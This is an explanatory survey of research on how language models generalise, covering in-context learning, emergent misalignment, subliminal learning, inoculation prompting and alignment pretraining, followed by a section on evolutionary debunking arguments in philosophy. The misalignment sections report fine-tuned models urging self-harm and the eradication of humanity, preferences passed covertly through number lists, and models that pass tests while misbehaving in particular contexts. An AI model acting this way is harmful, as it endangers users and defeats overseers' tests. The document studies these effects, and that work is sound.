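More tasks delay this change, because the memorising predictor has more to store and its advantage in loss shrinks. If α were ½, for example, doubling ΔK and halving ΔL would make N* sixteen times as large. With enough tasks, the change may come too late to observe.

The formula, with only three fitted constants, accounted for about 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on the linear regression tasks used in training. Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet extended the analysis to new tasks. They also found that wider networks memorise more, as if they penalised complexity less.

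Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the generalising predictor. In their urn task, models trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) suggest there are two thresholds. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one.

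Gibson and colleagues traced memorising and generalising to different circuits. The generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them, much as in the example of Ilka Brandt. The memorising circuit summarises the whole sequence to identify the chain, then retrieves its stored probabilities. Below the first threshold, the memorising circuit develops before the generalising one can. Between the two thresholds, the network generalises for a while, then memorises. Above the second, the network seems unable to store the chains reliably, so Gibson and colleagues expect it to keep generalising indefinitely.

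This last step is an extrapolation. The period of generalisation grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains and K₂ the second threshold, so it quadrupled each time K₂ − K halved. The formula becomes infinite at K₂, but a finite experiment cannot confirm that the period does too.

These results suggest that a network learns a general procedure when it trains on varied tasks, but memorises answers when it trains on too few. How many tasks are too few depends on how much the network can store and how long it trains. We can't tell from the training loss which of the two it has learned. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily regardless of the number of tasks, while the error on new tasks falls when there are many tasks and rises when there are few.

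### From new tasks to new families

All the new tasks in the regression experiments were weighted sums, like the training tasks. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a new task from recovering one seen in training, and notes that success may depend on how the new task relates to the training tasks.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) also trained transformers on weighted sums. Each task had ten weights whose squares add up to 1, so it was a point on a sphere. They trained only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole and tested on the whole sphere. Models trained on narrow regions worked well only inside them. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, the models did equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. The best predictor for the training region alone would never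 select a task outside it, just as the memorising predictor could not go above a slope of 1.

However, a region of 120 degrees covers about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions, so these models had trained on most of the family. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, but the threshold was still around 120 degrees. Models trained on too few tasks failed even inside the training region, and models trained on many tasks from a narrow region succeeded only within that region.

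Results are worse when the new task belongs to a family the model wasn't trained on. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on straight lines and cosine waves. It made good predictions from examples of either, but erratic ones when the examples came from a line and a wave added together in similar proportions. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range.

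A model can do badly on a family of functions only slightly different from the one it was trained on. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained another model on weighted sums of twenty numbers in which only two weights were nonzero. It performed poorly when all twenty were nonzero, though an ordinary linear method would handle both cases. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two kinds did about as well on each as a model trained on that kind alone.

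Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* On unfamiliar tasks, their models behaved as if they were choosing a function of a kind seen in pretraining and adjusting it to fit the examples. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) describes successful in-context learning similarly. Pretraining stores the structure that a family of tasks shares, and the prompt mainly locates the new task within that family. A model can then learn from very few examples, but only if the new task has that structure.

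A learned procedure can therefore work on tasks beyond those used to train it, but most of the evidence so far comes from tasks of the same family. The limits are hard to determine for large language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

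## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

A narrow set of fine-tuning examples doesn't settle how broadly a model will generalise from them. A model trained on examples of bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice, to give bad advice on any subject, or to harm people whenever it can. All three would produce the training answers, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias. Researchers deliberately built this kind of ambiguity into the data for the grammar experiments, but almost any narrow dataset has it.

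### Insecure code and old names for birds

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but its answers to unrelated questions also changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or the developers' intentions.

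In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the training examples so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models fine-tuned on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Giordani (2025) points out in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the answers in the two datasets were identical and only the requests differed. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, because what the model learned also depended on the request that the code answered.

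The training answers don't have to be harmful either. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while one fine-tuned on popular tastes did not.

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported other unexpectedly broad generalisations, some unrelated to harm. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions one in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The bird names contain no information about the number of states, so the model must have relied on a link between the old names and their period that it had already learned in pretraining.

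### Why the broad solution may be easier to reach

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that a model reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team supported this with measures of efficiency and stability.

A solution can be efficient by fitting the data with a small change in the weights. A toy model shows how earlier training could then determine whether the solution is broad or narrow. In the model, the harmfulness of an answer is the sum of two terms, each a feature times its weight. The general feature is 3 for every request for advice, and the medical feature is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning raises the harmfulness of medical answers to 1.

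The narrow solution gives the general feature a weight of 0 and the medical feature a weight of 1. Gradient descent instead changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1 and stops at 0.3 and 0.1, a change about a third as large as the narrow solution requires. The harmfulness of non-medical advice is then 3 × 0.3, or 0.9. If pretraining had left the general feature at 1/3 instead of 3, the same examples would give weights of 0.3 and 0.9, and the harmfulness of non-medical advice would be 0.1.

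Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training, hoping that some runs would fit the advice equally well but behave better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested the models on more questions. They used one model and one dataset, so the result shows only that the narrow solution is hard to reach by adjusting the step size.

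### Characters learned from text

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain these results by the characters a model learns to imitate. To predict text well, a model has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say. Later training refines one of these characters, or personas, into the helpful Assistant that users talk to. To predict what a new training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. They expect training to make the Assistant more like that character in general, much as selecting for one trait in a species can change other traits correlated with it.

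The strictest version of this idea treats fine-tuning as updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. A careful assistant would write insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one half the time. One insecure answer reduces the odds to about 2 to 1, and a second makes it 96% likely that the Assistant is malicious. But if a teacher asks for insecure code, either assistant would write it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1.

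This explains the teaching control and the bird names, which suggest a nineteenth-century speaker. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside a model. In a 2025 study of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. Harmful behaviour increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

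Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the internal evidence look too favourable.

### Erosion and distance

Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away earlier safety training, so that the model's pretrained behaviour returns. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The pretrained version and the version fine-tuned on insecure code assigned similar probabilities to harmful answers, while the version with safety training assigned them much lower probabilities.

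Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted to chemistry questions on a website. The lowest-rated answers produced more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones produced some. This fits erosion better than a malicious character, since it is hard to see why a well-received chemistry answer would suggest a malicious author.

But reversion can only be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, question by question. On the two larger question sets, the harmlessness scores usually differed, and their correlation averaged only about 0.3. Reversion also doesn't explain the bird names result, since a pretrained model doesn't normally answer as if it were the nineteenth century.

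Giordani also compared the gradients from the original insecure-code examples with those from the teaching version. Although the answers were identical, the gradients were often at right angles or opposed. This fits the difference in behaviour, but he subtracted the average gradient first, which can make gradients look more opposed than they are. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, but become exact opposites when their average, (10, 0), is subtracted.

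Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a simpler account, in which bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on each test prompt and measured its distance from the average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. That figure is based on averages of up to twenty prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. It also comes from the best-performing layer of each network, though the pattern appeared in many layers.

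This distance may be a rough proxy for the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. It helps predict which inputs a habit will spread to, but not which habit will spread. For example, training a model on insecure code could have spread the code's style to its other answers instead of the code's harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues note that such models also give more code-like answers to other questions.

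Li and colleagues tested the persona account by comparing fine-tuning with two ways of prompting a model to play an evil character. The table gives averages over four models, with the fine-tuned versions trained on insecure code. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Correlation between distance and harmfulness | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
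| An instruction to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | +0.43 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning gave a consistent decline with distance, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. The result is strong evidence against a complete switch of persona but weaker evidence against a partial one, because a model could take on a persona more fully in contexts that resemble its training.

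Misalignment also depends on the format of the examples. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The persona account doesn't obviously predict this, since bad medical advice should suggest the same character in either format.

Researchers also disagree about whether different datasets cause misalignment through the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the direction of internal activity associated with misalignment was very similar in models misaligned by different datasets. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice in Olmo-3.1-32B, where the similarity was 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it was −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned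 answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives some evidence for a shared change. It reports that three of the five most important attention heads were in the same places in every misaligned model it examined, though heads in the same place may still do different things.

### Results on newer models

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on thirteen datasets with the same settings. They tested each model on eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of its training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their measure of the change is

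(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5 because it covers half the possible increase. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
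| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused most of the effect. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. But Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because of the training method, LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In this model, the addition left much of the network unchanged. The result for Ministral-3-14B is also uncertain because its scores on tests of ability fell by nearly seven percentage points, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

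The eight questions that Betley and colleagues first used can miss such changes. The models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, yet they had become more discriminatory, with a change of 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.2. Narrow fine-tuning therefore leads to several different patterns of bad behaviour, which fits the idea that models adopt a range of characters better than the idea that they adopt a single evil one.

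The same data and settings affected these models very differently, so the models must have had different biases beforehand. The models also differ in architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from earlier training.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

The persona account relies on what the training answers reveal about their author. Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025, in which the answers appear to reveal nothing about their author. As Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then use the rest to fine-tune a "student", which is the same model without the instruction about cats. The student may then name the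 cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

A short calculation shows how unrelated data could pass on a trait when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through a small change Δ to those weights. For an input x, let J(x) be the list of the output's sensitivities to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)·Δ. One gradient step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, with half the squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights by

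η (J(x)·Δ) J(x)

The inner product of this change with Δ is η (J(x)·Δ)², which is never negative. The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If Δ was a small step of gradient descent on some loss, such as one that falls when the model praises cats, the student's step will also tend to reduce that loss, or at least not raise it.

Suppose a network has two weights. Its output on a number prompt has sensitivities (1, 1) to them, and its score for "cat" has sensitivities (1, 0). The teacher's first weight rises by 0.1, which raises both outputs by 0.1. A student trained to match the number output raises each weight by 0.05, so its cat score rises by 0.05. If the cat score instead had sensitivities (1, −1), the same training would leave it unchanged. Training on the numbers transfers the preference only because of how the two outputs depend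 on the same weights. The numbers have no hidden meaning that any reader could learn.

The calculation covers one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, but in the procedure above the teacher got its preference from a prompt. The argument therefore applies only if the prompt acts like a small change in weights.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile and depends on the rank of the LoRA addition, which limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can have. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but one for dolphins didn't pass on at all. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

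The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Before training, one model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with its default system prompt, it named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when given that prompt and 12.9% without it. For cats and eagles, most of the effect came from the computation at a single word in the prompt, the model's name.

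### Prompts that explain the behaviour

The teaching control suggests a way to change what a model learns from bad examples. Tan and colleagues include in the training prompts an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove it after training, a method they call inoculation prompting. In a simple test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

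They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and unpopular tastes. The trained models gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary prompts but still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that mentioned code but not its flaws had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model as a whole. Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical model of this in *Inoculation Prompting*, another 2025 paper. Suppose training rewards a habit at a level of 0.9 and the model starts at 0.1, so ordinary training has a gap of 0.8 to close. If an instruction already raises the habit to 0.8, training closes a gap of only 0.1, and at most about that much carries over when the instruction is gone. As this predicts,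 Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training left less of it afterwards.

The persona account explains inoculation differently. An assistant that writes insecure code when asked to is following instructions, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. The two explanations are compatible, because an answer that fits the Assistant's existing character is also unsurprising.

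In another experiment, Tan and colleagues found that what a small model learned from the same examples and prompts depended on its earlier training. They first trained the model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before it.

Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour completely. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code", which was not used in training, could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which some countermeasures only hid the problem, so models passed standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts.

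### Pretraining on accounts of AI behaviour

If fine-tuning draws on characters from pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change the result. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant. The table shows how often the models chose the bad one.

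| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to situations the documents did not cover. But the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model that predicts an AI assistant would choose well may not behave well when it acts.

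All four models then went through the same further training in helpful and safe conversation. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on unchanged data. The models' choices already differed before the further training, and part of that difference may have persisted, so this result doesn't establish an acquired bias.

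The model pretrained on accounts of bad behaviour is more informative, because it began with a higher rate of bad choices than the model with unchanged data but had a lower rate after the same further training. The two models probably learned differently from the same examples, since an initial difference that merely persisted would not have reversed. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. However, their error bars reflect variation across prompt wordings, not across repeated training runs, so the reversal could still be due to chance.

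## Natural selection on belief-forming mechanisms and on beliefs

Natural selection shaped the capacities people use to form beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to trust those beliefs or to doubt them. The answer depends partly on whether selection favoured particular beliefs or ways of forming beliefs.

### Why selection mostly acts on mechanisms

A woman eats some white berries, falls ill and concludes that they are poisonous. Her children can inherit the capacities that led her to this belief, such as taste, memory and a tendency to connect an illness with the last unfamiliar food. They won't inherit the belief itself, though she may teach it to them.

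Natural selection can make a trait more common only if individuals differ in it, the difference affects how many offspring they leave, and the offspring tend to inherit it. Beliefs that people acquire during their lives fail the last condition. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes this point about the judgement that we ought to help those who help us. If some people accept it and others don't, the reason is probably culture or upbringing rather than genes. But she thinks our ancestors could inherit a more basic, unreflective pull towards a response, like the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks. Van Eyghen and Bennett, who debate whether selection favoured true religious beliefs, also take selection to act on belief-forming faculties, because it is hard to see how it could act on the beliefs themselves.

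Selection on a mechanism can still come close to selection on a belief. Suppose one forager learns from illness which berries to avoid, while another is born with a disgust for white berries and learns nothing from illness. In a valley where only the white berries are poisonous, both can avoid them. On an island where only the red ones are poisonous, only the first forager can learn to avoid them. The second forager's mechanism produces the same answer everywhere, so selecting the mechanism amounts to selecting the answer. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how much a mechanism's conclusions vary with experience.

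Selection explains why a trait is common in a population, but not why a particular individual has it. Schechter, in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, illustrates this with dice. Someone rolls a great many sets of five dice, each set a different colour, and throws away every set that doesn't come up all sixes. Throwing the others away explains why only sixes remain, but not why one of the remaining sets, such as the faded blue one, came up all sixes, which was luck. Likewise, selection might explain why most people reason reliably, but any one person's reliability comes from heredity and, further back, from chance mutations. Schechter admits that this answer is less satisfying when applied to oneself.

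### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Some traits spread only because they come with others. In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection for a trait that gives an advantage from mere selection of a trait that comes with it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, by Wilkins and Griffiths, illustrates this with frogs that signal by holding up a back leg, spreading the toes and waving the foot. The signal is quiet, so it may not attract predators, and other frogs can notice it in noisy places. Leg-waving has evolved several times, in species that live in noisy, fast-running streams, so its main advantage was probably that it works in noise. If so, there was selection for a signal that works in noise, but only selection of a quiet one.

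In the same way, there was selection for true belief if a mechanism spread because the beliefs it produced were true. If the beliefs helped for some other reason and just happened to be true, there was only selection of true beliefs.

Wilkins and Griffiths think it is confused to ask, as sceptics often do, whether selection favoured truth or fitness. A trait is an adaptation only if it spread by increasing fitness, so fitness can't be a rival explanation of any adaptation. Leg-waving, for example, increased fitness by working in noise. Forming true beliefs is likewise one way to increase fitness. A sceptic therefore has to name a specific benefit other than true belief that the belief-forming mechanism provided.

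### Debunking arguments

Sceptical arguments from evolution belong to a more general type. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives their structure:

- **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
- **Epistemic premise:** the process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the belief is unjustified.

If someone learns that she formed a belief by flipping a coin, she should stop relying on that belief. Most off-track processes are less random. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

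The causal premise requires more than showing that a belief has some causes unrelated to its truth, because every belief does. Einstein might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity if he had had more musical talent, but this casts no doubt on the theory. The off-track process has to explain the belief so fully that no process that tracks the truth contributes to it. If the believer later found good reasons and now holds the belief because of them, the argument fails.

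A successful debunking argument removes a justification for a belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. Both sides of a dispute may lose their justifications in this way.

Some moral philosophers use debunking arguments against particular intuitions. Many people think it is worse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others than to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Joshua Greene suggested that selection gave people a strong aversion to close-range violence, which is ancient, but not to newer, less direct ways of killing. He and Peter Singer conclude that the intuition deserves little weight. Kahane objects that such arguments are hard to limit to particular intuitions. If evolution does not track the truth about value in general, they also undermine the evaluative beliefs that the debunker wants to keep.

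### The Milvian bridge

Wilkins and Griffiths reply to evolutionary scepticism one domain at a time. Their "Milvian bridge" links the facts in a domain to the evolutionary success of beliefs about them, in a way that makes it reasonable to accept and act on the beliefs our evolved faculties produce there. It is named after the battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312, which Constantine was traditionally said to have won because his Christian beliefs were true.

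For everyday beliefs about bodies, objects and other people, Wilkins and Griffiths think the link between true belief and success is direct. An animal that acts as if the world is a certain way usually succeeds if the world is that way and wastes effort if it isn't. They also argue that selection would have worked against the human brain, which makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, unless it had a benefit. They can't see what the basic benefit of cognition could be other than tracking the truth. Schechter, in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, also doesn't find it puzzling that people are reliable about medium-sized objects, since there are at least outline explanations of how perception works and how it evolved.

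Natural selection can favour accurate beliefs without making people right about everything. Accuracy takes energy that the body could use for repair or reproduction, so a quick rule that is usually right may be better than a slow one that always is. Wilkins and Griffiths compare human errors to rabbits' failures to escape predators, which aren't evidence against selection for the ability to escape.

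Scientific beliefs have no direct link to reproductive success, because understanding quantum mechanics did not help anyone's ancestors have more children. But people can use their everyday faculties to check scientific data and arguments, and to find faults in those faculties, such as visual illusions. Wilkins and Griffiths call this an indirect bridge.

They find no bridge between moral truth and the evolutionary success of moral beliefs. Darwin remarked that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Modern evolutionary explanations of morality also don't refer to moral facts. Evolutionary explanations of religion likewise don't depend on whether any religion is true. In some, belief in God helps believers by showing their commitment to a community, while in others it is a side effect of a tendency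 to suspect that someone is behind every significant event.

| Beliefs | Link between truth and evolutionary success | Another possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Direct | Not needed |
| Scientific | Indirect, through everyday faculties | Not needed |
| Moral | None | Moral beliefs don't have to track independent facts |
| Religious | None | The same, though few believers accept it |

### Objections to the principle

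The Milvian bridge principle is a claim about what it is reasonable to believe, which is arguably an evaluative matter. If there is no Milvian bridge for evaluative beliefs, the principle seems to fail its own test. *Evolutionary Debunking* (Kyriacou, 2019) raises "companions in guilt" objections, that a test meant for suspect beliefs also discredits beliefs its defenders want to keep. Wilkins and Griffiths could answer that the principle, like science, has indirect support because people can argue for it with faculties they already trust. But a moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, could then ask why argument can't support moral beliefs too.

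The principle also doesn't specify how true a belief has to be. According to physics, a table is mostly empty space, so the everyday belief that it is solid may be only approximately true. Van Eyghen and Bennett note that someone who mistakes the table for a smooth rock will behave much the same way, and they leave open how close to the truth a belief must be.

A third dispute is over which domains have a bridge. In 2010, David Enoch argued that survival is good and that selection favours beliefs that promote it, so some of the moral beliefs selection favours will be true. Van Eyghen proposes a similar link for religion, arguing that true beliefs about God help people to flourish. Bennett replies that Buddhists, Hindus and Christians all flourish, and that we would need to know which religion is true before we could tell whether its truth was what helped. Enoch's argument has a similar weakness,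 because it relies on the moral belief that survival is good to show that moral beliefs are reliable.

Wilkins and Griffiths use evolutionary biology to defend the observations on which biology depends, so one might also object that their argument is circular. This matters less than it may seem, because the sceptic relies on evolutionary biology too, and Wilkins and Griffiths only have to show that it gives no new reason for doubt.

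### An argument for trust

The indirect bridge for science suggests a more general argument:

1. Natural selection favoured a certain mechanism.
2. It did so because the mechanism gave true beliefs in some domain.
3. The same mechanism works in a new domain.
4. So its conclusions in the new domain deserve trust.

For example, suppose selection favoured hunters who could work out from footprints which animal had passed and how fast it was moving. Palaeontologists seem to use the same ability on dinosaur tracks. If selection made the ability reliable on antelope tracks, the argument goes, we have some reason to trust it on dinosaur tracks.

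The first premise is an empirical claim and can easily be false. Traits spread by chance, as side effects of other traits, and through culture, as well as by natural selection. Street warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. The brain uses a lot of energy, which suggests that cognition as a whole had benefits, but not that selection favoured each thing people can do with it. Reading footprints, for example, might be a skill that hunters taught their children and that relies on abilities that evolved for other purposes.

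### Behaviour that succeeds on false beliefs

Alvin Plantinga attacks the second premise by arguing that if minds evolved by natural selection without a creator, we have no reason to think that any of our beliefs are true. Selection acts on behaviour, and false beliefs can produce behaviour that aids survival. In an example that Van Eyghen and Bennett retell, someone believes that a predator is cute and that the best way to pet it is to run away. This person survives just as well as someone who knows that the predator is dangerous.

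The example is more convincing for a single belief than for a belief-forming mechanism. Someone who thought that running away was the way to pet animals would also run from his own dog. To treat every animal sensibly, he would need different false beliefs about different animals, and the mechanism that produced them would have to distinguish dangerous animals from harmless ones. It would be simpler for that mechanism to produce true beliefs about which animals are dangerous.

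Natural selection can leave false beliefs in place when they lead to the same behaviour as true ones. People who thought that every animal contained a spirit, and that the spirits in tigers were dangerous, would avoid tigers as well as anyone else. Selection therefore gives us some reason to trust the distinctions that guide action, such as the one between tigers and lambs, but much less reason to trust beliefs about the underlying nature of things.

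Plantinga also doubts that a purely physical account of the mind can explain how the content of a belief affects behaviour. If content had no effect, true beliefs couldn't help anyone survive. The reply from Wilkins and Griffiths assumes that content does affect behaviour.

### False alarms that pay

In a 1990 book, Stephen Stich accepts that minds evolved but argues that natural selection doesn't guarantee reliable belief-forming mechanisms. Selection doesn't always produce the best mechanism available, since chance can eliminate a good one. Also, the mechanism that best helps an organism survive may not be the one that is right most often.

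Natural selection can favour an unreliable belief-forming mechanism. Suppose an animal hears a rustle, and it loses 100 units of fitness if it ignores a predator and 1 unit if it flees from a false alarm. If the probability of a predator is p, the animal loses an average of 100p units by ignoring the rustle and 1 − p units by fleeing. It loses less fitness by fleeing whenever p is greater than 1/101, so it should flee even when there is almost certainly no predator.

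The table compares two mechanisms over 1,000 rustles, of which 20 come from predators. The first mechanism always concludes that there is a predator, so the animal flees. The second always concludes that there isn't, so the animal stays.

| Conclusion | Correct | Cost of missed predators | Cost of false alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "predator" | 2% | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Always "no predator" | 98% | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

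The mechanism that is wrong 98% of the time costs less than half as much.

One reply is that the calculation concerns action, not belief. People insure their houses without believing the houses will burn down. An animal could likewise flee while accurately estimating the chance of a predator at 2%. Keeping the estimate separate from the losses would even be an advantage when the losses change. If the animal is starving and fleeing means abandoning its only food, a false alarm might mean a loss of 50 instead of 1. Fleeing is then the better choice only if p is above one third. An animal that estimates the chance at 2% will stay and eat, while one that concludes "predator" will flee.

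This reply shows that frequent false alarms don't require false beliefs, but selection may have produced false beliefs anyway. A tendency to suspect an agent behind every event would produce them. Wilkins and Griffiths also cite a 2009 review in which Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett concluded that people's unrealistically positive views of themselves are the most plausible case of selection favouring false beliefs. Wilkins and Griffiths think such departures from the truth could evolve only in minds that already tracked it, just as harmless insects evolve to look like poisonous ones only where poisonous ones exist. They may be right, but we can't use their argument to work out which of our beliefs are the exceptions.

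### From predators to geometry

Schechter's work on logic bears on the second and third premises. He asks why people's considered beliefs about logic are mostly true. He argues that these beliefs come from deductive reasoning, and that reasoning with reliable rules helped our ancestors. If an animal believes that a predator is in one of two groves and then learns that the predator isn't in the second, the animal gains by concluding that it is in the first. The conclusion puts information the animal already had into a form it can act on.

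Schechter insists that an explanation of why people use reliable rules has to mention the rules' reliability. If our ancestors had acquired the rules for an unrelated reason, it would still be an accident that the rules are reliable. That would be selection of reliable rules but not selection for them, because the rules would not have been selected for their reliability.

He accepts Stich's point that the fittest mechanism isn't always the most reliable, but thinks it applies less strongly to deduction. Deduction is too slow to be much use when a rustle in the grass might be a predator. It suits long-term planning, where mistakes have serious consequences and there is time to think. There is also no obvious reason why a general-purpose method of reasoning would be biased towards false alarms over missed predators.

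However, our ancestors gained nothing from reasoning correctly about algebraic geometry, so we still need to explain why the rules work there too. Schechter thinks this is a by-product. One of the simplest rules, "from 'A or B' and 'not B', infer A", doesn't mention any subject. A version that worked only for predators and food would need an extra condition, making it more complicated but no more useful. The simplest way to reason reliably about predators is therefore to use rules that are reliable about everything. Schechter offers this as a plausible sketch, not an established history.

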